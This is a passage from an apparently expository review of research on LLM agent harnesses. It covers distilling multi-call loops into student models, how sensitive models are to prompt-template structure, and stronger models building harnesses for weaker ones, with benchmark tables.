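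The theorem implies that any given model of this kind will fail on some sufficiently large maps. It doesn't establish how large those maps are, or whether proofs and bug fixes resemble them. The route-finding also comes from an ordinary search algorithm that a person put in the harness. A strong model with a command shell could write that algorithm itself in about ten lines of Python. So the theorem doesn't conflict with Freehand, which also calls the model many times and lets it run programs but leaves the procedure to the model.

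### Training the loop into the model

Gai and colleagues also tested whether training can give a model the benefit of the loop. They ran a model in a harness, recorded everything it did, and trained a second model, the student, to reproduce those records in one pass.

Their most realistic test used competition maths and a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, with extended reasoning switched off. The harness arranged the calls as a tree. The largest tree had 85 calls. First, 64 calls each attempted the problem. Then 16 calls each read four of those attempts and wrote a new solution, four more calls did the same with those 16 solutions, and a final call produced the answer.

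On 500 held-out problems, a single attempt was correct about 31% of the time, and the harness's full tree was correct 43.6% of the time. Students of the same size levelled off near 36%. Making more of the student's weights trainable added only 2.2 points, but a larger student with 4 billion parameters scored higher than the harness.

So the loop gave a small model some of a larger model's ability, using 85 times as many calls. The main comparison doesn't include a majority vote over 85 independent answers, so the gain may not come from the tree structure. The experiment also doesn't show what the 1.7-billion-parameter model would have scored with its reasoning switched on.

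In another experiment, longer reasoning did close such a gap. Gai and colleagues trained tiny models to evaluate arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, one operation at a time. Each model learned to write out only the first L steps before answering. In the harness, the model proposed 16 candidates for each next step and a checker picked a valid one. Accuracy with the harness was high for every L. Without it, accuracy was far lower for small L, then jumped between 18 and 19 steps and matched the harness at 19 and 20, where the model wrote out all or nearly all of the calculation.

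Student models also learned simple loops more easily. In a bracket-matching task, one harness estimated the chance of success at each step and could backtrack repeatedly, and a same-size student never matched its performance. Another harness deleted a fixed number of tokens after an error and tried again. A same-size student matched that harness, but did worse on examples unlike its training data.

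The last experiment tested QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model that is stronger for its size and was trained extensively on olympiad proofs. On 300 problems, no tree of up to seven calls gave a clear gain. A tree of 40 calls gave a clear gain. This suggests that a well-trained model may get nothing from a small loop and still benefit from a big one, so testing with only a few extra calls could lead to the wrong conclusion that the model no longer needs a harness.

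### Sensitivity does not fall steadily with strength

*It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) directly tested whether stronger models need less structure and didn't find that pattern, although Freehand and Ramp's data both suggest it. The test covered six models, three levels of structure and 24 small tasks on a made-up folder of 12 files, with each combination run once, for 432 runs in total.

Cho uses "harness" for a prompt template. All the files were in the prompt and the model had no tools, so each run was closer to a single call than to a loop. The light template contained a role and the task. The balanced one added four process steps and a list of files the model could change. The strict one had six stages, success criteria and instructions for checking the work. These are the shares of tasks each model completed:

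| Model | Tier | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Frontier, chat | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Frontier, reasoning | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Strong open | 95.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Constrained | 0.0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 (3B) | Constrained | 16.7% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Constrained | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

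The gains from the strict template did not increase steadily down the table. One of the two frontier models did best with that template, while the other did much worse with it. The three smallest models had three different patterns, and Gemma 4 did equally well with all the templates.

Some of these differences are probably real, but others could be noise. Each task is worth 4.2 points. Gemini completed 23 tasks with the light template and 14 with the balanced one, and a paired test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation (p of about 0.01 or less). Qwen3.5-122B completed 21, 18 and 22, which could easily be noise. Three of the four tiers contain only one model, so the results describe these six models better than the tiers. Most of the models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

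Gemini's failures under the longer templates were all formatting errors. It added explanatory text around answers that had to contain only structured data, probably because the template asked it to plan and report. A few lines of code to extract the data could have made many of those answers usable. This mismatch between the prompt and the checker would make a capable model look as if it needed less guidance in general.

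Loops with real feedback don't show a steady trend either. In the pencil puzzles, rule feedback helped GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting far more than Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* suggests that on short, self-contained problems, extra structure mostly makes up for gaps in weaker models, while on long jobs across a whole repository, tracking progress and checking the work helps strong models finish what they couldn't finish alone. Rajasekaran's experience with the evaluator fits this.

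### Strong models that build harnesses for weaker ones

If weaker models still benefit from a harness, a stronger model can write it for them. GPT-5.6 Sol did this for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *Evo-Bench*, and Claude Code did it for GPT-OSS-120B in Lee and colleagues' experiments. The strong model is then a one-time cost. Suppose the harness costs $500 to build and lets the weaker model do a task as well as the strong one for $0.30 instead of $1.50. The harness pays for itself after about 420 tasks. More often, the weaker model closes only part of the gap, and the owner has to decide how much the remaining failures cost.

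How much a harness helps depends on the kind of help it gives. *Agentic Harness Engineering* froze a harness that an agent had improved automatically and ran it with models from three other families. All of them improved, and those with the most room to improve gained the most. In separate tests of the parts, the new tools, the long-term memory and the code that runs between the model and its tools each helped, but the rewritten instructions on their own made results worse. Advice about how to work seems to transfer least well, and Freehand leaves it out.

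Sometimes the useful code is very simple. In a chess competition between models, 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. *AUTOHARNESS* had the same model write a harness over a few rounds, using feedback from the game. The harness blocked every illegal move in 145 different games. It was evidently easier for the model to write down the rules once, with a chance to test them, than to follow them on every move.

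A harness that relies on the weak model's own judgement does much less for it. *Harness-Zero* (2026) compared two ways of improving on mini-SWE-agent, using a benchmark called USPTO. One was an automatically improved code harness. In the other, a second copy of the same model reviewed the first copy's steps and could replace them, with or without guidance learned from earlier runs:

| Set-up | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
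|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| Improved code harness | 58.0% | 48.0% |
| Reviewer without guidance | 32.3% | 12.0% |
| Reviewer with guidance | 57.0% | 36.0% |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the guided reviewer did about as well as the code harness. With Qwen, the weaker model, it scored 12 points lower than the harness. The Qwen reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it checked, and its changes did more harm than good. When the reviewer had no guidance, Qwen did worse than it did with no reviewer.
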